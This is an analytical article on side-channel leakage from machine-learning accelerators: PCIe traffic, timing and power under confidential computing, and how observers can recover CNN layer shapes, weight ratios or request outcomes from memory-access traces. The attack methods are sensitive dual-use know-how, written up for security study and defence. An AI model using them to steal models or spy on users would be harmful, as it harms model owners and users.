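# Side-channel leakage from accelerator memory accesses, PCIe traffic and execution timing in machine learning

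## Accelerators, observers and side channels

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing, traffic volume or power draw, from which an observer can infer secrets. Machine-learning jobs produce many such signals. Most of these jobs run on an accelerator, a chip built for machine-learning arithmetic. This is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) and sometimes a more specialised design such as Google's TPU or the Graphcore IPU. The accelerator sits in a server, called the host, whose CPU and main memory supply it with code and data over a bus called PCIe. Operators can encrypt this data, but an observer can still measure how many bytes cross the bus, in which direction and when.

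*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) presents a chip that keeps models and data encrypted everywhere except inside its own package. The paper's threat model excludes most leakage through timing, traffic and power. How much this leakage reveals depends on what a job moves across the bus and who is observing.

### A training step

The root complex connects PCIe devices to the CPU and main memory (*IOTLB-SC*, 2022), and traffic passes through it in packets. *Hermes Attack* (2020) describes packets with a 16-byte header, which contains fields such as the address, and a payload of at most 512 bytes. Moving one megabyte therefore takes about two thousand packets.

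The accelerator normally reads and writes host memory by direct memory access (DMA), without the CPU copying each byte. The data must stay in place for this to work, so programs use pinned memory, which *Pinned memory* (ezyang, 2026) describes as memory the operating system will not swap or move. An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) translates the addresses that the device issues into host pages it may access, using tables that are also in host memory. These lookups create additional traffic, and *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that a tenant on a different GPU can detect it.

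Before the first training step, the host sends the accelerator its program and the model's initial weights, the numbers that training will adjust. At each step, it sends a minibatch (the training examples for that step) and commands that start kernels (the small programs an accelerator runs). A minibatch of 256 colour images at 224 by 224 pixels, with one byte per colour value, is about 38.5 MB.

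*MONET* (2026) divides a training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update. The forward pass runs the examples through the model's layers, each of which produces intermediate results called activations. The backward pass uses the activations to compute gradients, which indicate how to change each weight, and the weight update makes those changes. According to *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026), this requires GPU memory for the weights, the gradients, the activations and the optimiser's running statistics. If all of these fit in GPU memory, none of them has to cross the bus.

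The accelerator sends back very little data after an ordinary training step, perhaps the loss (the model's measured error) and the overall size of the gradient. Occasionally the job also writes a checkpoint, a saved copy from which it can restart, and *GoCkpt* (2025) counts both the weights and the optimiser state as part of it. The common optimiser Adam keeps two statistics per weight, so a model with one billion weights, trained with Adam in 32-bit numbers, has a checkpoint of about 12 GB. The checkpoint is sent in one burst, and anyone who can measure that burst can roughly estimate the model's size.

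Engineers keep data on the accelerator mainly for speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports measured bandwidths on NVIDIA's B300 GPU of about 55 GB/s from host to GPU and about 3,160 GB/s within the GPU's own memory. But GPU memory is limited, and the H100, an earlier NVIDIA chip, has 80 GB, according to Stanford lecture slides (2025).

When a model does not fit in GPU memory, engineers can keep part of it in host memory, which changes the traffic over the bus. In the offloaded training that *GreedySnake* (2025) describes, the GPU loads one layer's weights, computes, and sends that layer's input activations to storage. During the backward pass, it loads the weights and activations again and sends back gradients. The bus traffic therefore reflects the model's structure, layer by layer and in order.

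### A language-model request

A request begins with a smaller transfer. The serving software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), writes their ID numbers into a pinned buffer and copies them to the accelerator. At four bytes per token, a 4,096-token prompt is 16 KB.

The work then has two phases, as defined in Bhatele's University of Maryland lecture slides. In prefill, the accelerator processes the input tokens and fills the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so the model can reuse them for each new one. In decode, it produces output tokens one at a time. The cache is far larger than the prompt. *Framing LLM Inference* calculates its size for a model with 80 layers, each storing 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value has 128 numbers of two bytes each. A token therefore takes $80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2 = 327{,}680$ bytes,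 where the last 2 counts the key and the value, and the whole prompt takes about 1.34 GB.

So 16 KB crosses the bus and 1.34 GB appears in GPU memory, where a bus observer does not see it.

Decode requires more frequent communication between the host and the accelerator than prefill, because for every token the host launches kernels and reads back the chosen token. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, built a minimal version of this loop with 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each plus an output layer, and it made about 181 kernel launches per step. That is 36 times 5, plus 1, so an observer who can count launches has much of the information needed to infer the number of layers. If software records the whole step once and replays it with a single command, the launch count is hidden, but the timing of the steps is still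 visible. Prefill accounts for most of the delay before the first token, and the number of decode steps determines how long the rest takes.

When GPU memory runs short, the serving software swaps the cache to host memory. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) puts the volume at 400 KB per token for OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model. Some deployments also use CPU offloading, which keeps weights in host memory and streams them to the GPU as the model generates. In one case, Song and colleagues measured about 8 GB/s of weights entering the GPU and about 1 GB/s of activations and cache data leaving it throughout generation.

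### What encryption leaves visible

NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and the Graphcore design both encrypt with AES-GCM, whose output is as long as its input plus a fixed-size tag. Encryption hides the values crossing the bus but not the size or direction of each transfer, and it changes the timing only by the encryption delay.

Hardware along a packet's path has to read its header to know where to deliver it. PCIe 6.0 has an option to encrypt part of the address, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Partial Header Encryption In Integrity And Data Encryption For PCIe* describes as a defence against side-channel analysis of headers. The weakest setting hides only where an access falls within a 256 KB block, and the strongest hides its position within 4 TB, but both leave routing information readable.

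Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that an H100 in confidential mode encrypts command payloads but leaves most of the surrounding metadata in plaintext.

Careless encryption can also reveal contents. *Here is a GIFT* points out that if a system encrypts each token separately and always in the same way, identical tokens produce identical ciphertext, so an observer can see every repetition. Mixing a fresh random value into each encryption prevents this but doesn't hide length.

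### The observers

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) classifies attackers by whether they have physical access to the hardware or work remotely, and by whether they only observe or also interfere. A finer classification is useful for accelerators in shared servers, so the table lists attackers from those with the least access to those with the most physical access.

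| Observer | Position | Can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Remote user | Sends requests over the network, or watches someone else's encrypted connection | Delay before the first token, gaps between tokens, sizes and times of network packets |
| Co-located tenant on another chip | Rents a different accelerator in the same server | How long the tenant's own host-memory reads and bus transfers take |
| Co-located tenant on the same chip | Shares one accelerator with the victim | Slowdown of the tenant's own kernels, effects of shared caches, delays when the chip switches jobs |
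| Malicious host software | Controls the operating system or hypervisor | Addresses, sizes, directions and times of transfers; commands and their unencrypted metadata |
| Person with a bus probe | Attaches an analyser to PCIe or to memory wires | Packet headers, payload sizes and exact times; payloads too, if unencrypted |
| Person with an antenna or power meter | Stands near the chip or taps its power supply | Power draw and electromagnetic emission over time |

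Neither kind of co-located tenant needs special privileges. The attacker in Song and colleagues' experiments runs ordinary code and times reads of a buffer it owns. Which attacks work from the same chip depends on how the operator divides it. Wang and Oswald (2024) note in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* that NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service runs several programs on one GPU without properly separating their address spaces, whereas Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) gives each user dedicated compute units, memory and cache.

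Confidential computing is meant to protect against malicious host software. Such software can interfere as well as observe. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, it may alter traffic between CPU and GPU, update the GPU's firmware or move the GPU from one customer's virtual machine to another's. A bus probe requires physical access to the machine but gives a cleaner view. *Hermes Attack* assumes the attacker has a PCIe protocol analyser, a tool hardware engineers use for debugging.

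An antenna or a power meter doesn't reveal addresses, but it does pick up arithmetic inside the chip that never reaches a bus, so keeping data on the chip offers no protection against it. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack, BarraCUDA, that recovered the weights of convolutional layers (common in image models) from a GPU's emissions. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) concerns the extraction of output tokens and user prompts from language models on edge devices, which are outside the data centre.

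These roles can overlap. A cloud provider that turns on its customers holds the bottom three rows of the table at once.

### Structural and content leakage

Structural leakage reveals a job's layer sizes, minibatch size, number of steps or output length, while content leakage reveals the weights, training examples, prompts or outputs themselves.

Who is harmed depends on what leaks. Leaked layer sizes mostly harm the model's owner, because a competitor can copy the architecture without paying for the experiments that led to it. Leaked weights harm the owner much more, because the competitor then has the model itself. They may also harm people whose data was used in training. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that models can retain parts of their training data, which could let attackers test whether a person's record was in the set or reconstruct it. Leaked prompts and outputs expose the user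 directly.

*CloakLM* (2026), a defence against theft of model weights, excludes timing attacks based on congestion and shared machines on the ground that they reveal only coarse properties such as model size or architecture. This seems to understate the risk. Output length is also a coarse property, but Song and colleagues used it to infer whether a language model had refused a request. The inference works only for models whose refusals are shorter than their answers, and it is unreliable even for those. When it works, another user of the same server learns that someone made a request the model treated as forbidden, without seeing the prompt.

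### Scoring an inference

The observer collects a trace, a sequence of measurements taken while the job runs, and tries to infer a secret from it. Researchers report the success of these attempts in several ways, and the numbers are easy to misread.

AUC is the probability that a detector ranks an active case above an idle one. Suppose a tenant's memory reads take 871, 876 and 878 nanoseconds while the victim is working, and 870, 872 and 873 while it is idle. The active reading is higher in seven of the nine possible active-idle pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.0. An AUC well below 0.5 is also useful, because the observer can reverse the detector's ranking.

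Song and colleagues' detector scored 0.888 at distinguishing half-second intervals of text generation from idle ones. The victim was active in 76.3% of those intervals, so labelling every interval active would have given an accuracy of 76.3% and an AUC of 0.5.

Spearman correlation measures whether two lists put things in the same order. If $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ the number of items, then, with no ties,

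$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose four outputs have 10, 50, 120 and 400 tokens, and an observer sees activity lasting 1.0, 3.2, 2.9 and 9.5 seconds. The durations put the middle two in the wrong order, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and Spearman's $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Song and colleagues report 0.99 for output length. That doesn't show that the observer can recover exact token counts, because $\rho$ measures only ordering and would be 1.0 even if every estimate were double the truth. The 0.99 figure also covers only the roughly two thirds of runs in which the attacker's software could separate one request from the next.

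Mutual information measures, in bits, how much a reading reduces uncertainty about the secret:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the secret before the reading, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty after it. A yes-or-no secret with even odds has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the reading indicates the correct answer 90% of the time, whichever answer is correct, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reading supplied 0.53 bits. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, the secret was which of five memory footprints the victim was using, with an uncertainty of $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. A single reading supplied 0.86 bits, and a classifier picked the right footprint 42% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. An observer who can take many readings may do better, provided the noise differs between readings.

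### What a trusted execution environment promises

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a job from the machine's owner and proves to remote parties what is running. Asad and Grunseid divide these guarantees into confidentiality (the host cannot read the job's memory), integrity (the hardware detects tampering) and attestation (the hardware signs a measurement of the loaded software, which a customer can check before sending any data). Wang and Oswald distinguish CPU designs that protect a single process, such as Intel SGX, from those that protect a whole virtual machine, such as AMD SEV and Intel TDX. Most GPU TEEs rely on a CPU TEE to protect the driver software on the host.

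Nothing in that list covers timing or traffic volume. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA does restrict fine-grained timers on its confidential GPUs to make timing attacks harder. But Vaswani and colleagues wrote in 2022 that side-channel leakage was "still often considered out of scope" for TEEs, and their own threat model generally excludes traffic analysis, power consumption, timing and physical probes on the chip. They do aim to protect against inference from memory access patterns, and they expected the Graphcore design to help, partly because each job has the whole chip to itself.

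## The case that dense training on a dedicated chip leaks little

Vaswani and colleagues added security hardware, the IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), to Graphcore's chip. Their appendix has a table of possible attacks on ITX, which includes their opinion on how much the channels outside their threat model reveal. Three rows of the table deal with side channels.

The table lists a defence for the IPU's own memory because the entire chip belongs to one job at a time, so another tenant cannot observe accesses to it. The table lists no defence for host memory and the PCIe bus. An attacker can observe the access patterns there, but these "do not leak much information in the BSP model". (BSP, or bulk synchronous parallel, organises the chip's work in cycles called supersteps.) The patterns reveal, for example, the size and number of minibatches but not their contents. The table also lists no defence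 for power and timing. An attacker can measure the power draw or the duration of a superstep, but this "does not leak much information for typical ML tasks".

ITX closes one channel and leaves the other two open, on the judgement that they leak little. That judgement depends on how the chip works and on the kind of training it runs. This is typically dense training, in which every step uses every weight, whatever the data.

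### How the chip runs a job

The chip, a GC200, has 1,472 tiles, each a core with its own small memory, for a total of about 900 MB. Reading tile memory always takes the same time. On a GPU, a read is fast if the value is in a cache and slow if it has to come from the GPU's main memory, so the timing depends on what the job, or someone else's job, touched recently. The GC200 has no such caches. It also doesn't need speculative execution, in which a processor guesses its next instructions to hide delays. Speculative execution has made many attacks on CPUs possible.

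At the start of a superstep, every tile waits at a barrier until all the others arrive. The tiles then exchange data, and after that each one computes using only its own memory until the next barrier. If $c_i$ is the computing time of tile $i$, the superstep takes

$$t = t_{\text{barrier}} + t_{\text{exchange}} + \max_i c_i$$

because all the tiles wait for the slowest. Someone who times a superstep gets a single number for 1,472 tiles, and a tile that runs slightly slower because of its data affects that number only if it finishes last.

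Graphcore's compiler, Poplar, plans the training job before it starts. It assigns each part of each layer to a tile and schedules when each thread runs and when the tiles read from or write to host memory. On a GPU, the host's driver and runtime start kernels throughout the job, so host software can observe a much finer sequence of events. With ITX, the host mostly copies encrypted minibatches into a buffer, and the tiles fetch them from there. The chip can then run many supersteps without the host.

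A security controller on the board also wipes all tile memory before a job begins and again when it ends, so a later job cannot read what an earlier one left there. Vaswani and colleagues consider exclusive use of the chip practical because most AI jobs need at least one whole accelerator anyway. Exclusive use does not protect against a tenant on a different chip in the same server.

### Equal shapes, equal traces

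Execution is data-oblivious if its observable trace is the same for all secret inputs of the same size. Ordinary matrix multiplication is data-oblivious, at least in its memory accesses, because it combines every row with every column whatever their values. A decision tree isn't, because the path through its branches depends on the example, and an observer who sees the memory addresses can follow that path.

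*Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) aimed to hold machine learning on CPUs with TEEs to this standard before the IPU work. Cédric Fournet and Kapil Vaswani, who co-wrote that paper, later worked on ITX.

The argument for the IPU can be put formally. Let $X$ be the secret data, $S = s(X)$ its shape (the number of examples, their size, the minibatch size, the number of steps and the model's architecture) and $T$ the trace. Real timings vary a little from run to run, so the condition concerns probabilities:

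$$\Pr(T=t \mid X=x) = \Pr(T=t \mid X=x') \quad \text{whenever } s(x)=s(x')$$

If this holds, the trace depends on the data only through the shape, and so $I(X;T \mid S) = 0$. An observer who already knows the shape gains nothing from the trace. For an observer who doesn't know it, the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(X;T) = I(S;T) + I(X;T \mid S) = I(S;T) \le H(S)$$

which means the trace can reveal the shape and nothing beyond it. (This treats the encrypted payloads as random noise, which is reasonable as long as the encryption is sound.)

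The result protects training examples much better than it protects the model's design. Layer sizes are part of $S$, so the result gives no assurance to a company that considers its architecture a trade secret.

A malicious host can also interfere, for instance by delaying a minibatch and then timing the chip's response to it. This doesn't help the host if the chip is data-oblivious. The host's first action depends only on what it already knows, the chip's response depends only on that action and the shape, and the same is true of every later exchange. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument for its own system, which sends fixed-size messages to a cloud GPU at a fixed rate. The host can delay the messages, but the delays don't carry information about the data.

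The 2022 paper leaves most of this reasoning implicit. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues explain more of it in a later conference version, *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (2023). They write that because a trusted compiler schedules everything in advance, it is possible to check at compile time that memory accesses don't depend on the data, and to add padding where they do. They don't report building this check. They also argue that fixed memory latency makes all traffic with the host occur at fixed intervals, so an attacker can time a whole minibatch but not each layer.

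### A CIFAR-10 run seen from the bus

To test ITX, Vaswani and colleagues trained ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks, on CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. At one byte per colour value, each image is $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ bytes. The smallest network, ResNet-20, used minibatches of 64 images. The illustrative arithmetic that follows is based on these settings rather than on recorded traffic.

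ITX transfers data in encrypted frames of at most 1,024 bytes. Each frame begins with a 16-byte initialisation vector (IV), a number that must never repeat under the same key, and ends with a 16-byte authentication tag, which leaves 992 bytes for data. A minibatch of 64 images is 196,608 bytes, so it needs 199 frames ($196{,}608 / 992 \approx 198.2$). An epoch, or one pass through the 50,000 training images, takes 782 steps if the program keeps the last minibatch, which has only 16 images. The full run of 32 epochs then has 25,024 steps.

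An observer can easily read these numbers because the IV travels in plaintext. The compiler builds the IV from the type of the data stream, the stream's identifying number and the frame's position in the stream. Images and labels travel in separate streams, and so does data from different providers. If two hospitals train a model together, the host can see roughly how many records each one supplied. For a rare disease, that count may itself be sensitive.

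The 199 frames could hold 64 small photographs, but they could also hold 16 colour images of 64 by 64 pixels or 192 greyscale images of 32 by 32, since each batch comes to exactly 196,608 bytes. The number of frames used for labels might show which batch was sent. The smallest ITX frame is 128 bytes, with 96 for data. If each label takes four bytes and the labels are sent in these small frames, 16 labels need one frame, 64 need three and 192 need eight. If the frames are 1,024 bytes, each set of labels fits in one frame, so the count doesn't distinguish the batches.

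The traffic doesn't reveal the contents of the training data, the learning rate or the starting weights. Fifty thousand medical scans of the same size would produce the same frames as 50,000 pictures of frogs and lorries. The traffic would also look the same if someone shuffled the labels at random, even though the network would then learn nothing useful.

Timing also leaks some information about the model. The table below gives the time per minibatch for the three networks tested. The times are calculated from the throughput Vaswani and colleagues measured without encryption, because their encrypted figures include one-time setup costs.

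| Network | Images per minibatch | Frames per minibatch | Images per second | Time per minibatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 64 | 199 | 27,430 | 2.3 ms |
| ResNet-56 | 32 | 100 | 8,846 | 3.6 ms |
| ResNet-110 | 16 | 50 | 2,939 | 5.4 ms |

An observer who knew the job was one of these three could tell which from a few steps. Without that knowledge, the observer could only roughly estimate the computation per image from the step time. A deep, narrow network can take as long as a shallow, wide one.

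An observer could use checkpoints to narrow down the model further. ResNet-110 has about 1.7 million weights, or 6.8 MB in 32-bit numbers. Each tile writes its own share of the checkpoint. If the compiler spread the weights evenly, each share would be about 4,620 bytes, which takes five full-size frames. An observer who saw five frames from every tile could conclude that the model had between about 1.46 and 1.83 million weights, or twice as many if they were stored as 16-bit numbers. The split may be uneven, which the observer would also see, because each checkpoint frame's IV includes the number of the tile that wrote it. Neither version of the paper measures whether this would reveal layer sizes, which depends on how the compiler divides layers among tiles.

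The program's size, however, seems well hidden. In the loading code printed in the 2023 version, each tile fetches enough frames to fill its memory, no matter how short its program is.

### Timing and power under test

Neither version reports a side-channel experiment. The tests cover training speed and accuracy, and whether the security hardware behaves as specified. The 2022 paper leaves "in-depth hardware security analysis" and attempts to defeat the protection for future work. The claim that little leaks therefore rests on reasoning from the design, and each premise needs checking.

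The best available evidence on timing comes from Hunt and colleagues, whom the 2023 version cites. They ran ResNet50, a larger image-recognition network, on an AMD GPU and recorded how long each kernel took. A classifier trained only on those times could tell which of two classes an encrypted image belonged to with 78% accuracy. With four classes, its accuracy was 42%, against 25% for guessing. Given only the total time for each image, the classifier did little better than chance.

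This supports the view that timing a whole minibatch reveals much less than timing each layer. It also suggests why the IPU might do better than the AMD GPU that Hunt and colleagues used. They suspect that the GPU took a different amount of time to multiply by zero. When they set all the network's weights to zero, so that every image produced the same multiplications by zero, the attack did little better than guessing. An IPU whose instructions take a fixed time wouldn't have this problem, though Vaswani and colleagues claim exact scheduling only for "most instructions".

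Mixing classes within a minibatch also weakens the signal. With four classes and minibatches of 32 images, Hunt and colleagues identified the main class 65.4% of the time when all the images belonged to it, but 29.3% of the time when only a quarter did. Training programs usually shuffle their data, so most minibatches are closer to the mixed case.

But these experiments used inference, and the whole-image timing test used one image at a time. An observer of training gets far more readings. If each of the 25,024 steps in the ResNet-20 run leaked a thousandth of a bit, and no two steps repeated the same information, the total would be 25 bits. That isn't much compared with a 153.6 MB dataset, but it could be enough to answer a few specific questions about it. Ruling this out would take measurements on an actual IPU.

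The table and the 2023 text also differ somewhat on what an attacker can time. The text refers to whole minibatches, the unit visible to host software on the bus, while both versions of the table refer to single supersteps. Someone with a power probe can plausibly see supersteps, because the chip's activity changes as it moves between waiting, exchanging and computing. Those timings may be closer to the layer-by-layer times that worked for Hunt and colleagues.

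The premise of equal traces looks weakest for power. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran the same matrix multiplication at the same size on an NVIDIA A100 with different numbers in the matrices, and the power draw varied by up to 67%.

The difference in power can also produce a difference in timing. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes one of these comparisons, in which the GPU performed 19.4 trillion operations per second when the matrix values were fixed and 18.6 trillion when they were random. For these matrices of 16,384 rows and columns, that is about 0.45 seconds against 0.47. The random values brought the chip close to its power limit, and a GPU lowers its clock speed to stay within that limit, as *CompPow* (2026) observed during matrix multiplications.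 When the chip stays well below the limit, the timing difference can disappear. *Supercharging Olmo-core* also describes tests by Gregersen and colleagues (2024), who chose a matrix size that avoided consistent slowing from the power limit. Power changed by nearly 40% in those tests, but average running times matched to within microseconds.

These results come from GPUs, and a matrix of fixed values differs from a random one much more than two minibatches of photographs differ from each other. The IPU in the ITX tests also ran at a reduced 900 MHz, which probably kept it further from any power limit. Even so, the GPU results undercut the assumption that power depends only on shape, and the BarraCUDA attack, which recovered weights from a GPU's emissions, shows that such differences can leak content.

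### Stopping rules, checkpoints and larger models

The number of steps is part of the shape, which the formal argument treats as public. That is harmless if the number is fixed in advance, as it was in Vaswani and colleagues' tests. But when they describe the superstep cycle, their example is a job that repeats until the loss falls below a threshold, so the number of steps depends on the data.

The shuffled-label run is the clearest case. If training runs for a fixed number of epochs, an observer on the bus cannot distinguish it from a normal run. If training stops at a loss threshold instead, the shuffled-label run would take much longer, or might never stop, and an observer on the host would know that something about the data was hard to learn. If the job checks its loss once per epoch, for at most 64 epochs, the stopping time carries at most $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits. Someone who could compare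 several runs, with and without one hospital's records, would learn more. Fixing the number of epochs removes the leak but wastes some computation.

Other training methods break the premise more thoroughly. In sparse attention, for example, the values being processed determine what is read. The compile-time check described in the 2023 version would have to detect and pad such methods.

Checkpoint metadata is a smaller concern. ITX encrypts the weights in a checkpoint but stores the current position in each data stream in plaintext, so that the untrusted host software can resume the job from the right place. An attacker who is counting frames on the bus already knows these positions. They matter more if someone who did not watch the training later obtains a stored checkpoint, since they reveal how far it had progressed.

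The links between chips are a more serious gap. The ITX prototype doesn't encrypt traffic from one IPU to another, so if a job used several chips, a person with a probe on those links could directly read whatever passed between them, such as activations or gradients. Vaswani and colleagues attribute the missing encryption to constraints on the prototype and say that a later chip could include encryption engines for these links. Their software supported only one IPU, so they didn't test a job that would have been exposed. Even with encryption, the size and timing of each transfer would depend on where the compiler splits the model.

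How often this matters depends on how much fits on one chip. Training with Adam in 32-bit numbers takes 16 bytes per weight, including the gradient, so 900 MB holds about 56 million weights, before counting activations, the program or the data. ResNet-110 fits easily, but a language model with a billion weights would need at least 18 such chips. If the job instead keeps part of the model in memory outside the chip, an observer on the memory wires can see which parts it fetches and when.

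## Recovering layer shapes from off-chip memory accesses

Most accelerators can't hold a whole model on the chip, so they fetch weights from external memory as needed and write each layer's results back there. Encryption hides the contents but not the addresses, which the memory chips need to locate the data. *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) assumes an attacker who sees every address in plaintext, can tell reads from writes, and can time each one precisely. An attacker can often work out the shape of every layer from this information.

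Researchers developed the method on convolutional networks. The input to a convolutional layer is a stack of equally sized grids called channels, such as the red, green and blue parts of a photograph. The layer slides small blocks of weights called filters across it. Each filter covers all the input channels and produces one output channel. The stride is the number of positions a filter moves at each step, and padding is a border of zeros around the input.

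### Finding the layers

Each layer writes its output to memory, and the next layer reads it back. A read from addresses that the chip has just written therefore marks the start of a new layer. A simplified trace of two layers during inference looks like this:

| Order | Addresses | Direction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block A | Read | Input image |
| 2 | Block B | Read | Weights of layer 1 |
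| 3 | Block C | Write | Output of layer 1 |
| 4 | Block C | Read | Layer 2 has begun |
| 5 | Block D | Read | Weights of layer 2 |
| 6 | Block E | Write | Output of layer 2 |

The chip processes a layer in pieces, so a real trace mixes these reads and writes. The observer can still separate weights from activations because the chip reads weights but never writes them. If a much later layer reads block C again, the network has a shortcut that skips the layers in between.

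This way of spotting weights works for inference but not for training, where the chip rewrites the weights at every update. An observer of training would need another clue, such as each step's initial reads of weights that the previous step wrote.

Next, the observer counts distinct addresses to measure how much of each kind of data the layer uses. Total traffic would overstate this, because a chip with a small buffer may read the same input several times to apply different filters. Shrivastava and Sarangi point out that the repetition is also informative, because the number of times the chip reads an input value depends on the number of output channels, and the amount of traffic between a write and the matching read indicates the layer's size.

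The observer can convert a byte count into a number of values only if they also know the precision. An observer who supplied a 224 by 224 colour image knows that it has 150,528 values, so 301,056 bytes of input would mean two bytes per value. The weights may use a different precision.

*Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) describes an attack that uses only the rate of traffic on the memory bus and does not need memory addresses. A program finds the layer boundaries in the recorded traffic rates, and a classifier then estimates the dimensions of each layer.

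### Solving for the dimensions

Suppose a layer has a square input of width $X$ with $C$ channels, and $K$ square filters of width $R$. With stride $S$, padding $P$ on each side and output width $X'$, the volumes of input, weights and output are

$$V_{\text{in}} = X^2C, \qquad V_{\text{w}} = R^2CK, \qquad V_{\text{out}} = X'^2K$$

and the output width is

$$X' = \left\lfloor \frac{X-R+2P}{S} \right\rfloor + 1$$

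where the brackets mean rounding down. (The weight count leaves out biases, which add only one number per filter.)

For example, a layer with a 224×224×3 input, 9,408 weights and 802,816 outputs has $R^2K = 9{,}408/3 = 3{,}136 = 56^2$, so $R$ must divide 56, which leaves eight possible square filter sizes. For each size, the number of outputs determines the output width, and the last equation gives the strides and paddings that could produce that width. The table includes only padding narrower than the filter.

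| Filter width | Filters | Output width | Stride and padding that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,136 | 16 | Stride 14, no padding |
| 2 | 784 | 32 | Stride 7, no padding |
| 4 | 196 | 64 | None |
| 7 | 64 | 112 | Stride 2, padding 3 |
| 8 | 49 | 128 | None |
| 14 | 16 | 224 | Stride 1, with 6 rows of padding on one side and 7 on the other |
| 28 | 4 | 448 | None |
| 56 | 1 | 896 | None |

Designers usually choose odd filter widths so that the filter has a central position. This leaves widths of 1 and 7. A 1×1 filter with a stride of 14 would use only one pixel in 196. If the observer excludes strides larger than the filter, only the 7×7 filter with 64 output channels remains, which is the first layer of a standard ResNet. Its output is the next layer's input, so the observer knows $X$ and $C$ for that layer and can repeat the calculation.

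Pooling makes a layer's shape harder to recover. A pooling step shrinks the output by replacing each small patch with its largest or average value, and many accelerators do this before writing anything to memory. ResNet's first pooling step halves the width to 56, so the observer would see 200,704 outputs. A 7×7 filter with stride 2 followed by pooling would produce the same number of outputs as a 7×7 filter with stride 4 and no pooling. The version with pooling needs about 118 million multiplications and the other about 30 million, so the layer's execution time can help distinguish them.

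### Candidate networks

Hua, Zhang and Suh applied this reasoning to accelerators in *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-Channel Information Leaks* (2018). They assumed that all weights and activations cross the memory bus, and that the attacker can choose the inputs and observe all off-chip memory accesses and their timing. According to Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, the attack narrowed the possible structures to six for LeNet, a small network for reading digits, and 24 for AlexNet, a larger image-recognition network.

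AlexNet has extra candidates because different layer shapes can have the same number of weights and outputs. Its second layer has 256 filters of 5×5, followed by pooling, but 64 filters of 10×10 without pooling would also have 614,400 weights and write 43,264 outputs. The first layer also has two possible forms, and the fifth has six. The third layer's form depends on the second's, and the fourth has only one, so neither adds to the total of $2 \times 2 \times 6 = 24$.

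Hua and colleagues then trained all 24 candidates. The trained networks' accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%, and the real AlexNet came fourth with 57.3%. A thief who just wants a good image classifier therefore doesn't have to identify which candidate is the real AlexNet, though training any of them still takes data and computing time.

More layers don't necessarily mean many more candidates, because designers tend to repeat the same block. For SqueezeNet, a network built from eight similar modules, 329 combinations were consistent with the memory trace. Assuming that all the modules had the same structure reduced these to nine. The nine differed widely in accuracy after three passes through the training data, compared with the roughly 70 passes SqueezeNet's designers had used to train it.

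### Accelerators that skip zeros

The second stage of the 2018 attack extracts information about the weights. Many networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative outputs with zero, and some accelerators save traffic by not writing the zeros to memory. The volume of writes then depends on how many outputs are positive.

Suppose the attacker submits an image that is zero everywhere except for one pixel with brightness $x$. An output that uses this pixel, with weight $w$ and a constant bias $b$, is

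$$y = \max(0,\; wx+b)$$

The attacker varies the pixel's brightness $x$ until the write volume changes, at $x^*$. At that point $wx^*+b=0$, so $w/b=-1/x^*$. If $x^*=0.4$, for example, the weight is −2.5 times the bias. Repeating this with other pixels gives the filter's other weights as multiples of the same bias, so only the bias remains unknown for each filter. The method fails for any weight whose $x^*$ lies outside the range of brightness the system accepts.

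Wu, Tiwari and colleagues (2021), in *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, inferred a network's output from the memory accesses of a system that skips unimportant computations. With such skipping, two images of the same size no longer produce the same trace. This is content leakage, and the argument for dense training on the IPU doesn't apply to it.

Skipping zeros can also make the architecture harder to recover. Engineers often prune a network by setting many of its weights to zero, and an accelerator that stores only the remaining weights reads fewer than $R^2CK$ of them. The HuffDuff attack works despite this. Shrivastava and Sarangi describe its inputs as images with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. *SparseLock* (2023) explains that the attack exploits a boundary effect. At the edge of the image, part of the filter extends past the border and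 contributes nothing, so the number of non-zero outputs there differs from the number in the middle.

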